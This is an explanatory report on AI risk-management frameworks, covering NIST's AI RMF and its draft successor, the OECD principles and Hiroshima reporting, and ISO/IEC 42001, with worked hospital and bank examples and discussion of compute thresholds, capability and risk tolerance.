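# AI risk-management frameworks and how they cope with changing compute and capability

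## What is an AI risk-management framework, and why do compute and capability matter to it?

An AI risk-management framework is a document that sets out steps for identifying, measuring, reducing and reviewing the risks of an AI system. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written them. Their intended readers range from laboratories that train large language models to a town council that buys a chatbot. A few are legally binding and many are voluntary, but most share an approach to risk borrowed from other industries.

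### Risk, and the cycle for managing it

AI risk-management frameworks define risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act uses this definition in *Article 3*. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same one but also counts good consequences, so a risk in its sense can turn out to be an opportunity. A spam filter makes mistakes every day, but its risk is low because those mistakes rarely hurt anyone. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters among the applications that face minimal rules or none.

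The usual cycle also comes from general risk management. *Risk management* (2018), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for organisations of any kind, begins with assessment, which involves identifying risks, analysing them and judging which ones matter. It then covers treatment, monitoring and review.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy triage software that reads a nurse's notes at the emergency desk and ranks arriving patients by urgency. The staff first identify what could go wrong. The tool might rank a heart attack as a minor complaint, or a sprained ankle as an emergency. To assess these two risks, the staff run the tool on 10,000 old records with known outcomes. It ranks four gravely ill patients too low and 300 mild cases too high. With 50,000 arrivals a year, that comes to about 20 dangerous errors and 1,500 minor ones. The minor errors are 75 times as common,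 but the dangerous ones are the greater risk because each may kill a patient, while a minor error takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time.

Next, the hospital treats the risk by having a nurse check every patient the tool ranks low. The nurse catches 15 of the 20. The five missed are the residual risk, the standard term for what remains after treatment. Whether five is acceptable depends on the hospital's risk tolerance, which NIST deliberately leaves organisations to set, within the law and the norms of their sector. The hospital might accept five if nurses missed more such patients before it had the tool. NIST calls for this kind of comparison with a human baseline, but concedes that it is hard to standardise.

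Once the tool is running, the hospital monitors it, for instance by logging each time a nurse overrules the ranking. It also reviews the whole assessment from time to time. ISO stresses in the foreword to its 2018 standard that the process is iterative, and that new knowledge can lead an organisation to revise its controls at any stage. For example, the hospital may find one winter that its patients are older and sicker than those in the test. Or the vendor may send an update that replaces the model inside the tool, so that the test on the 10,000 old records no longer applies to the model in use.

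### Five kinds of document

People use "framework" for documents that vary widely in force. The loosest are general principles that governments agree on, such as the 2019 Recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Voluntary frameworks are more detailed but still not binding. The best known is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which NIST wrote at Congress's direction and describes as a "living document". A revision is in progress.

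An outside auditor can check an organisation against a certifiable standard and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is one such standard, and covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. The related ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance on managing risk. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also distinguishes the two by purpose. Laws such as the EU's AI Act impose duties and penalties.

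Finally, some AI developers write their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers use these policies to name worrying capabilities in advance and to explain how tests for those capabilities will affect decisions to develop or release a model.

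| Kind of document | Who writes it | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Governments acting together | Political commitment | OECD Recommendation on AI |
| Voluntary framework | A public agency | None of its own | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
| Certifiable standard | A standards body | Voluntary, with outside audit | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Law | A legislature | Binding, with penalties | EU AI Act |
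| Developer's safety policy | The company itself | The company's own commitment | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

A voluntary document can gain or lose legal force without any change to its text. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Colorado's original AI Act let companies base a legal defence on following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. This gave both documents some legal weight in the state until Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026.

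### Developers and deployers

A developer builds or trains an AI model or system. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for roughly the same role. A deployer puts a system to use, often one bought from a developer. In the triage case, the vendor is the developer and the hospital is the deployer, and neither can see the whole risk.

The vendor knows what data went into the tool, how it performed in the laboratory and which failures the engineers couldn't fix. The hospital knows or can find out things the vendor doesn't, such as how crowded the waiting room is and whether tired nurses stop questioning the ranking late at night, but it has to trust the vendor about most of the rest. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how others will use a system, and that deployers may not realise their particular use carries risks the developer didn't anticipate. The two may also measure risk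 differently, and the developer may not disclose its method.

Real supply chains are longer than this. The vendor may have built its tool on a third company's general-purpose model, one that can do a wide variety of tasks, in which case it depends on that company much as the hospital depends on the vendor. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) criticises NIST's framework for focusing mostly on a single organisation using a single system and mentioning supply chains only in passing. Information can easily get lost along the chain, including how much computing went into the underlying model.

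### Measuring compute

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, again and again as the computer works through the training data. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the process, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.)

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold used in EU law, would therefore take about a thousand of these chips a year, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at their rated speed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP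 to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer.

It is less clear where to stop counting compute. After the main training run, called pretraining, developers improve the model with smaller rounds of training. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, partly because in their 2024 data the later fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the compute. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting only pretraining can therefore miss much of the capability the measure is meant to track, and they rely on tests of the finished model to detect it. A recital to the EU's AI Act counts the later rounds too.

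Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it works on a task. A model can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by splitting the work among several copies of itself. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models improved with more inference compute only up to the amount per task used in their training. A model trained with up to 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning did no better with a million. Some recent models, according to Tillman, keep improving well past that point. With such a model, a deployer with a larger budget can get better results without further training.

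The third thing to measure is algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained per unit of training compute. It rises as researchers find better model designs and training methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later. AlexNet's original training ran longer than necessary; with a shorter original run, the gain would have been 30-fold.

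Effective compute puts the amount and the efficiency together:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP when methods are four times as efficient as on the reference date has 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The model should be about as good as one trained with four times the computation using the old methods. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result every year, effective compute doubles every year even if developers buy no more chips, as described in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022).

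The formula simplifies by treating the efficiency gain as one number for small and large runs alike. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces that number with a function of scale, because some innovations save a larger share of the compute in a big run than in a small one. A gain measured in a small experiment may therefore be the wrong multiplier for a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available).

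### From compute to capability, and from capability to risk

More compute has tended to make language models more capable because it improves pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. More compute allows a larger model and more data, and loss has fallen as compute has grown, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss has in turn tended to go with better performance on practical tasks. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn, among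 other things, to write code and solve science problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put numbers on the relation. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. With their average k of 0.168, that amount is about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). The average comes from only three model families, whose values range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Pilz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that large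 training runs also need talented researchers, and that access to the chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

Capability affects risk in two ways. Many abilities can be used for good or harm, so a model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for a thief. People also use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, which raises the stakes when it fails. Heim and Koessler, who make both points, add that better models also make fewer mistakes of some kinds, and that in 2024 nobody had the data to say which tendency was stronger. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well a society copes with attacks and failures. Even if the triage tool ran on a small model that took very little compute to train, it would still be dangerous because of the job the hospital gives it.

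Training compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each does so imperfectly, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend using it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can't test capability until there is a model. An early signal is useful when, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, capabilities advance quickly and evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

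The signal's usefulness depends on how steady those relations are. One criticism of the frameworks is that they assume a stable computing baseline, in which the amount, kind or use of computing behind a given level of capability stays roughly constant. If that assumption is wrong, a threshold or a completed assessment can go out of date.

In a related criticism, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that the EU, NIST and OECD documents treat what an assessor can see before deployment as a guide to harms that emerge only afterwards. By contrast, *CENTRY* (2026) says that NIST's framework, the ISO standards and the EU's AI Act treat risk management as continuous work rather than a one-off assessment. The two descriptions are compatible, since an organisation can review its systems every year without asking how much compute they depend on.

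## What does NIST's framework ask of developers and deployers?

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a resource to help organisations manage the risks of AI. The agency held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a letter on the second draft, applauded changes NIST had made after comments on the first. NIST published the一final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in January 2023.

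NIST's framework is voluntary and written for organisations of every size and sector. It lists outcomes, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", and each organisation chooses how to achieve them. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests ways to do so. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes, divides them into 72 subcategories under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation can work through all 72 or pick the ones it needs. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then start on Map, but allows any order after Govern.

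NIST sorts the work by task more than by type of company. Building, training and testing a model are development tasks. Deployment tasks include piloting a system, checking that it works with older software and making sure its use is legal. Buying a model is procurement. One company may do several of these. For example, a bank that buys a language model and fine-tunes it on its own records takes on part of the developer's job.

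Suppose a bank that handles 200,000 customer conversations a month buys access to a language model and uses it to run a chatbot in its app. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the bank is the deployer. The chatbot is supposed to explain fees, help customers who have lost a card, and pass everything else to staff.

### What makes a system trustworthy

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), another chapter of the framework, describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The right-hand column applies them to the bank.

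| Characteristic | Meaning | The bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does its intended job, and keeps doing it | Quotes the correct overdraft fee every time |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Does not talk a customer into paying a fraudster |
| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or fails gracefully | Cannot be tricked into revealing someone else's balance |
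| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Customers know they are talking to software and can complain to a named team |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | Staff can trace an answer to a page of the bank's terms |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects confidentiality and people's control over their data | Does not pass transcripts to the developer without consent |
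| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with discrimination and unequal performance | Works as well in Spanish as in English |

NIST treats validity and reliability as a precondition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. For example, a chatbot that makes up fees is not useful, even if it protects users' data.

The characteristics can also conflict. If the bank keeps full transcripts, its staff can find out why the chatbot misquoted a fee, but a thief who breaks into the archive gets a record of customers' finances. NIST's own examples include a conflict between accurate predictions and interpretable ones. NIST writes that an analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but that the choice depends on the values at stake. It also leaves the metrics for each characteristic, and the exact thresholds, to human judgement.

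### Govern and Map

Govern covers the organisation as a whole. Under Govern 1.3, an organisation needs a process for deciding how much risk management each system gets, based on the organisation's risk tolerance. The developer could meet this with a release policy that gives a minor update two weeks of testing and a new model two months. The bank could sort its AI tools into tiers and put software that summarises internal meetings in the lowest. The chatbot would go in a higher tier, since NIST suggests giving priority to systems that directly affect people or were trained on sensitive personal data.

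Govern 6.1 and 6.2 deal with third parties. Under 6.1, the bank would write a purchasing policy that lists what a vendor must disclose before the bank signs. Under 6.2, it would plan for the model failing. If the chatbot goes down on payday, for example, the chat window could switch to a simple menu while more staff answer the phones. The developer has suppliers too, and because 6.1 covers intellectual property, the developer would need a policy on using copyrighted text that it obtains from others. Under Govern 2.3, executives at both companies take responsibility for decisions about risk.

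An American bank has another reason to keep such records. In its supervisory framework, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of AI, including in customer service. The framework has sections on vendor risk, human oversight, testing and performance monitoring, so an examiner may want to see much of what NIST only recommends.

Map covers a single system and the setting where it will be used. Map 2.2 calls for a record of the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. The developer would write most of this record, including when the training data ends, which languages it tested and which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. The bank would add which answers the chatbot can give alone and which need a member of staff.

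The bank would do most of the work for Map 3.3, which covers the scope of the application. It would list permitted topics (fees, lost cards, opening hours) and forbidden ones (investment advice, decisions about loans). The developer could contribute an acceptable-use policy, though it knows little about the bank.

The subcategory Map 1.5 covers risk tolerance. The bank might write that at most one conversation in 1,000 may contain a mistake that costs the customer money. The developer also needs a tolerance, but for different harms, because hospitals, schools and people who want to write malware will also use its model.

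After mapping, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under NIST's framework, that includes deciding whether the problem needs AI at all. If nearly all the bank's customers ask about the same 30 fees, a searchable list might be enough.

### Measure and Manage

Under Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, beginning with the most significant, and records any risks it can't measure. Measure 2.1 calls for a record of the test sets, metrics and tools. The developer would meet both with a test report on the model, probably containing mostly public benchmark scores. Such a report provides little evidence of whether the model will get this bank's overdraft fee right. Measure 2.3 is more useful for that because it calls for evidence from conditions similar to actual use.

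The bank takes 5,000 questions from its old chat logs, 500 of them in Spanish, and runs them through the chatbot. Staff who had no part in setting it up mark the answers, in line with Measure 1.3, which calls for assessors other than the system's front-line developers. They find ten mistakes that would have cost a customer money, or two per 1,000 questions, which is twice the bank's limit.

Six of the ten mistakes are in Spanish, a rate of 12 per 1,000 questions, compared with about 0.9 per 1,000 for the 4,500 questions in English. A single average would hide this difference. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, gives the bank a reason to compare the two languages.

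In the Manage function, the organisation acts on the results. Manage 1.3 lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The bank avoids the Spanish problem by sending those conversations to bilingual staff, and accepts the rate of costly mistakes in English, which is just under its limit. If a tenth of its conversations are in Spanish, the chatbot now handles 180,000 a month and makes about 160 costly mistakes in them. These mistakes are residual risk, which the bank should document under Manage 1.4. Spanish speakers may also have to wait longer for an answer, which would be unfair to them.

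Four mistakes in 4,500 answers are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.3 mistakes per 1,000, so the true rate could be more than twice the limit. NIST wants performance assessments to include measures of uncertainty. In Measure 2.6, on safety, it also asks for a demonstration that residual risk is within tolerance. On a strict reading, the bank hasn't demonstrated this yet. A larger test would narrow the interval, but marking answers takes staff time, and NIST doesn't specify how much certainty is enough.

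Manage 1.1 covers the decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. The developer makes this decision when it releases the model, and the bank makes its own when it switches on the chatbot. Each should keep a signed record of its reasons. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for someone assigned to do it. At the bank, this could be a duty manager who can close the chat window at night without seeking further approval. The developer would need a way to withdraw a faulty version and return customers to the last good one. Both should also tell affected people about incidents, under Manage 4.3, and keep monitoring the system in use.

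In all this work, neither company has had to record how much compute was used to train the model. None of the 72 subcategories requires it, and there is no compute threshold (a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies). NIST discusses computing in terms of money, energy use and environmental damage, and Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training. The framework gives more attention to capability. Map 3.3 ties the scope of an application to what the system can do, and NIST tells users to keep mapping as capabilities change. But the organisation relies on its own tests and documents to find out what the system can do, so the whole exercise depends on the quality of those tests and documents.

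### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The bank itself chose the limit of one costly mistake in 1,000. A rival could choose an average of ten in 1,000, launch the same chatbot in both languages, and still truthfully say it had set a tolerance, tested against it and documented the result.

NIST accepts this because it thinks the right level of risk depends on the context and the use. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot giving opening hours would be alarming in one giving drug doses. Organisations also differ in their priorities and resources, and NIST expects that tolerances will probably shift as systems and social norms change. Where no law or industry rule sets a limit, it asks organisations to define a "reasonable" one. It also warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely, since this can use up resources that more serious problems need. NIST acknowledges that until people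 settle how to specify tolerance, a risk-management framework may not be ready to use in some contexts.

NIST's framework sets one limit: when a system's risks are unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. Its examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already happening, and the presence of catastrophic risks. This is strong language for a voluntary document, but the passage doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as present, and it doesn't name anyone outside the organisation to decide. A developer would therefore continue if it sincerely thought its model was safe, or if it hadn't checked carefully.

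In *Affirmative Safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose a different arrangement for high-risk AI, drawing on fields such as nuclear safety. A regulator would set thresholds for certain risks, and a developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below them. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with the company's information security and emergency plans. They compare this with NIST's framework, which lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The obvious worry is that the company that would profit from a release also decides how much danger other people should accept, and can change its threshold after a bad test result.

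NIST's argument from context works well for the bank, because the harm falls on the bank's own customers, who can complain or leave, and a regulator oversees the bank. A bank and a hospital need different thresholds. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because people with no connection to the developer would bear that harm, and it would be just as bad whichever company had trained the model. If two developers have equally dangerous models, it is hard to see what in their contexts would justify different thresholds.

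A threshold set by a regulator would also have problems, mainly with measurement. NIST notes a lack of consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk. The bank can count its mistakes in 5,000 answers, but nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting past ones. A developer that judges itself has the same difficulty, so this is a poor reason to leave the decision to the developer. A better defence of NIST is that its framework is voluntary, so a mandatory limit would have made no sense in it. The objection is therefore mostly a reason not to rely on the framework alone for the most dangerous models.

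NIST says that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the right incentives. It says these have to come from commitment at senior levels, and perhaps a change of culture in the organisation or the whole industry.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published version 1.0 of the framework about two months after ChatGPT became public. In an appendix, it listed the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, among the problems that earlier guidance could not address. NIST's solution was to write a profile, which adapts the framework to a particular sector, technology or use. An organisation can, for example, write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it would like to, then work on the gaps between them. NIST can also write a profile for a technology that many sectors use.

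The *Generative AI Profile* from NIST (2024), which the agency approved in July of that year, is of the second sort. It adds suggested actions for twelve areas of risk:

- information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or false statements that a model makes with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
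- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, or how people and the system work together
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- the value chain and the integration of components from other companies

Responsibility for the listed risks divides unevenly between the two companies in the example. The bank can do very little about weapons information beyond choosing a careful vendor and keeping its chatbot to banking. The developer has to address that risk in the model itself, since any customer might ask. Both companies have to deal with confabulation. The developer can train the model to make fewer false statements, but only the bank will notice if the chatbot promises a customer a fee waiver that doesn't exist. The bank would also have to consider human-AI configuration, since its staff may copy the chatbot's answers into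 emails without checking them.

The first item is probably the most important addition for the most capable models. Version 1.0 mentions catastrophic risks in only one passage and doesn't describe them. The Profile names a specific danger that developers can look for, which is at least a first step toward deciding when such a risk is present.

### The revision and the draft of version 2.0

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. According to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on the agency's website, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered an earlier revision to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In version 1.0, the clearest target is Govern 3, a category about the diversity of the workforce that manages AI risk. The three deletions affect which harms and values the document mentions,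 but do not directly affect how an organisation should respond to a more capable model.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The announcement's graphic still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the draft keeps the four functions. Under NIST's numbering rules, a change in the first digit marks a major revision, and a minor one would have been version 1.1.

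"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies must use the term, but the legal definition of AI has not changed, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general page on AI under a new heading. The heading is easy to misread because researchers usually keep the word for machines far more capable than people. The government's term also covers the bank's chatbot, and the OCC uses it for software that banks already run in fraud detection and customer service.

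The division of labour between developers and deployers is also still under discussion, at least for when something goes wrong. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss AI incidents, both attacks on AI systems and harms that the systems cause. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the resulting report, lists future work that includes exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. If the bank's chatbot started giving out wrong account details, the duty manager could shut it down under Manage 2.4, but the contract between the bank and the developer would largely determine which of them should then investigate and how much each should tell the other.

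## What do the OECD principles and the ISO standards add?

An organisation that follows NIST's framework chooses its own limits and checks its own work. The OECD principles and ISO standards are also voluntary, but they involve more outsiders. Governments have agreed on the OECD's principles, and companies publish how they manage risk under a related scheme. An outside auditor can inspect an organisation and certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001.

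### The five OECD principles

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is a political commitment without legal force, though the OECD expects the countries that sign up to do their best to carry it out. The first half contains five principles for everyone involved in AI:

- economic growth that benefits everyone, protects the environment and improves people's lives
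- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which covers privacy and fair treatment
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half contains recommendations for governments, such as funding research, helping workers who lose their jobs, and developing infrastructure that includes computing. The principles contain no compute threshold.

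The OECD addresses its principles to "AI actors", its term for anyone who plays an active role in the life of an AI system, from planning to retirement. For the bank's chatbot, that means the bank and the developer of the underlying model. Under the accountability principle, both should apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle", and keep doing so. They should also be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind the system's output. If the chatbot misquotes an overdraft fee in March and the customer complains in June, the bank should still be able to find out which version of the model gave the answer.

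Under the robustness principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", even when people misuse them in foreseeable ways. There should also be a way to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The principle doesn't assign anyone to build this mechanism, so the bank and the developer have to agree on who will.

Under the OECD's accountability principle, what is expected of an AI actor depends on its role, the context and the "state of the art". That last phrase means expectations can rise as testing methods improve, without any change to the text. But the OECD doesn't appoint anyone to decide what the state of the art is, and a developer could honestly believe that its two-year-old tests are still good enough.

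The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI and to reflect that some systems continue to evolve after deployment. The larger revision, in May 2024, added the passage on overriding and retiring systems, along with references to misuse, uses outside a system's intended purpose, misinformation and environmental sustainability. A year later the White House ordered NIST to remove misinformation and climate change from its own framework, so a company that follows both documents will find increasingly different guidance on these subjects.

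The 2024 revision also moved risk management from the robustness principle to accountability. In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) compared how 74 kinds of requirement in national AI rules matched the principles before and after the revision. The share of requirements under accountability rose to 32%. The move makes sense because managing risk is something people do, rather than a property of a system like robustness.

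An OECD committee must report by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that, on whether the Recommendation is still relevant. These are long gaps for AI, but the text is so general that a more capable model is unlikely to make it wrong.

### The Hiroshima Process

Principles this general leave companies to work out much of the detail. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Japan. Later that year it adopted a more detailed voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

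At the G7's request, the OECD set up a reporting framework for companies to explain how they carry out the code. It opened in February 2025 with 39 questions under seven themes, including risk identification, information security and AI safety research.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff don't verify the substance of what companies report. They confirm only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. A place on the OECD's public list is not a certificate. The OECD may remove an organisation that stops submitting annual reports, gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report, but someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover the false information first.

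In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round of reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). They read the 24 reports filed by organisations by late November 2025, ran a survey and held interviews. The reports were 9 to 60 pages long. Thirteen covered the whole organisation, ten mixed general policy with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results, so a bank choosing between two vendors could learn that both test their models but not which model did better.

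Some of the vagueness came from the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which covers the first 20 reports, found that participants strongly opposed any ranking because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. That is a real risk in a voluntary scheme. But without a way to compare reports, a company with weak practices can look much like one with strong practices, and neither gains much by improving. The reports did contain some useful information. For example, developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them.

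The OECD addressed some of these problems in version 2.0, which it launched on 28 May 2026. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now focus on the questions relevant to their role. Several questions combine tick boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. In its launch announcement, the OECD (2026) said that more than 50 organisations had pledged to take part. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September, so at least 20 of those organisations had yet to file. The next full analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

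Version 2.0 also includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through other software, often with little supervision. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot freeze cards and move money between a customer's accounts. The model and the compute used to train it haven't changed, but its mistakes can now do much more damage, which an assessment of the model alone would miss.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of the 26 have specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory available to the model. All 31 volunteered to report and described their own practices, so these practices may well be less common among other companies.

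### Due diligence and remedies

The OECD (2026) has also published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means finding and dealing with harm that a company might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its business partners. The guidance has six steps: the company builds responsible conduct into its policies, identifies harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks the results, tells people what it has done and, where appropriate, helps repair the damage.

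The last step is the clearest addition to NIST's framework. After the bank moved its Spanish conversations to staff, the chatbot still made about 160 costly mistakes a month in English, which the bank recorded as residual risk. Under the OECD guidance, the bank would also consider how to find and refund the customers affected by those mistakes. The OECD thinks other frameworks are less thorough about remedies and about consulting the people a system affects. As an example of consultation, it describes a company that asks doctors and patient groups about a medical system and learns that they care more about understanding its output than about a small gain in accuracy.

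The guidance also covers more of the supply chain, which it divides into three overlapping groups: suppliers of inputs, companies that develop or operate AI systems, and companies that use them. The suppliers include chipmakers, investors and cloud companies that rent out computing power. A company that sells the compute for a training run therefore has its own due diligence to do, even if it never sees the finished model. Companies that use AI can rank its risks against the other risks in their business, so a manufacturer might reasonably deal with dangerous machinery before its office chatbot.

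Anyone who thinks a company has violated the OECD's broader guidelines for multinationals can complain to a National Contact Point, an office that also promotes those guidelines. The complaint process is separate from legal liability, and the OECD warns companies not to rely on the AI guidance as a blueprint for complying with the law. According to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a page from Australia's contact point (AusNCP), the OECD planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 for comparing national frameworks with the guidance.

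OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, considers the guidance useful but was disappointed that it doesn't identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD left out particular risks so that the text would stay current. That is reasonable, since a list from 2019 would probably have missed most of the dangers of generative AI. But without a list, a company can more easily overlook risks it doesn't want to find. The OECD could have dealt with both concerns by publishing a separate list and updating it every year.

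### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs part of its work. It shares its structure with the ISO standards that companies have long used for quality and information security. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the August 2026 paper that compares it with NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's main annex, in addition to the requirements in Clauses 4 to 10.

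If the bank wanted a certificate, its managers would first decide which parts of the business the management system covers. They would adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for carrying it out. Staff would then assess the risks. They would also write an impact assessment for any system that could seriously affect individuals or society. The risk assessment starts from what the bank wants from its AI, while the impact assessment starts from the people the AI affects, such as a customer with little money who acts on a wrong answer about fees. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers impact assessments in more detail.

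Next, the bank would choose controls to deal with what it found. The annex has controls for data, human oversight, suppliers and other matters. The bank would write a Statement of Applicability, listing the controls it uses and justifying any it leaves out. Another annex lists sources of AI risk, including model drift, in which a system's performance worsens as conditions change. The chatbot might drift if the bank changed its fees and customers started asking questions that nobody had tested.

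The bank would also have to check that all this works. Internal auditors compare what staff do with what the policy and the standard require, managers review the results, and the bank corrects any failures. ISO calls the whole cycle Plan-Do-Check-Act, and it continues for as long as the organisation keeps the management system.

### What a certificate proves

An accredited certification body, independent of the bank, would carry out the external audit. The certificate attests that the organisation's management system meets the standard. It typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

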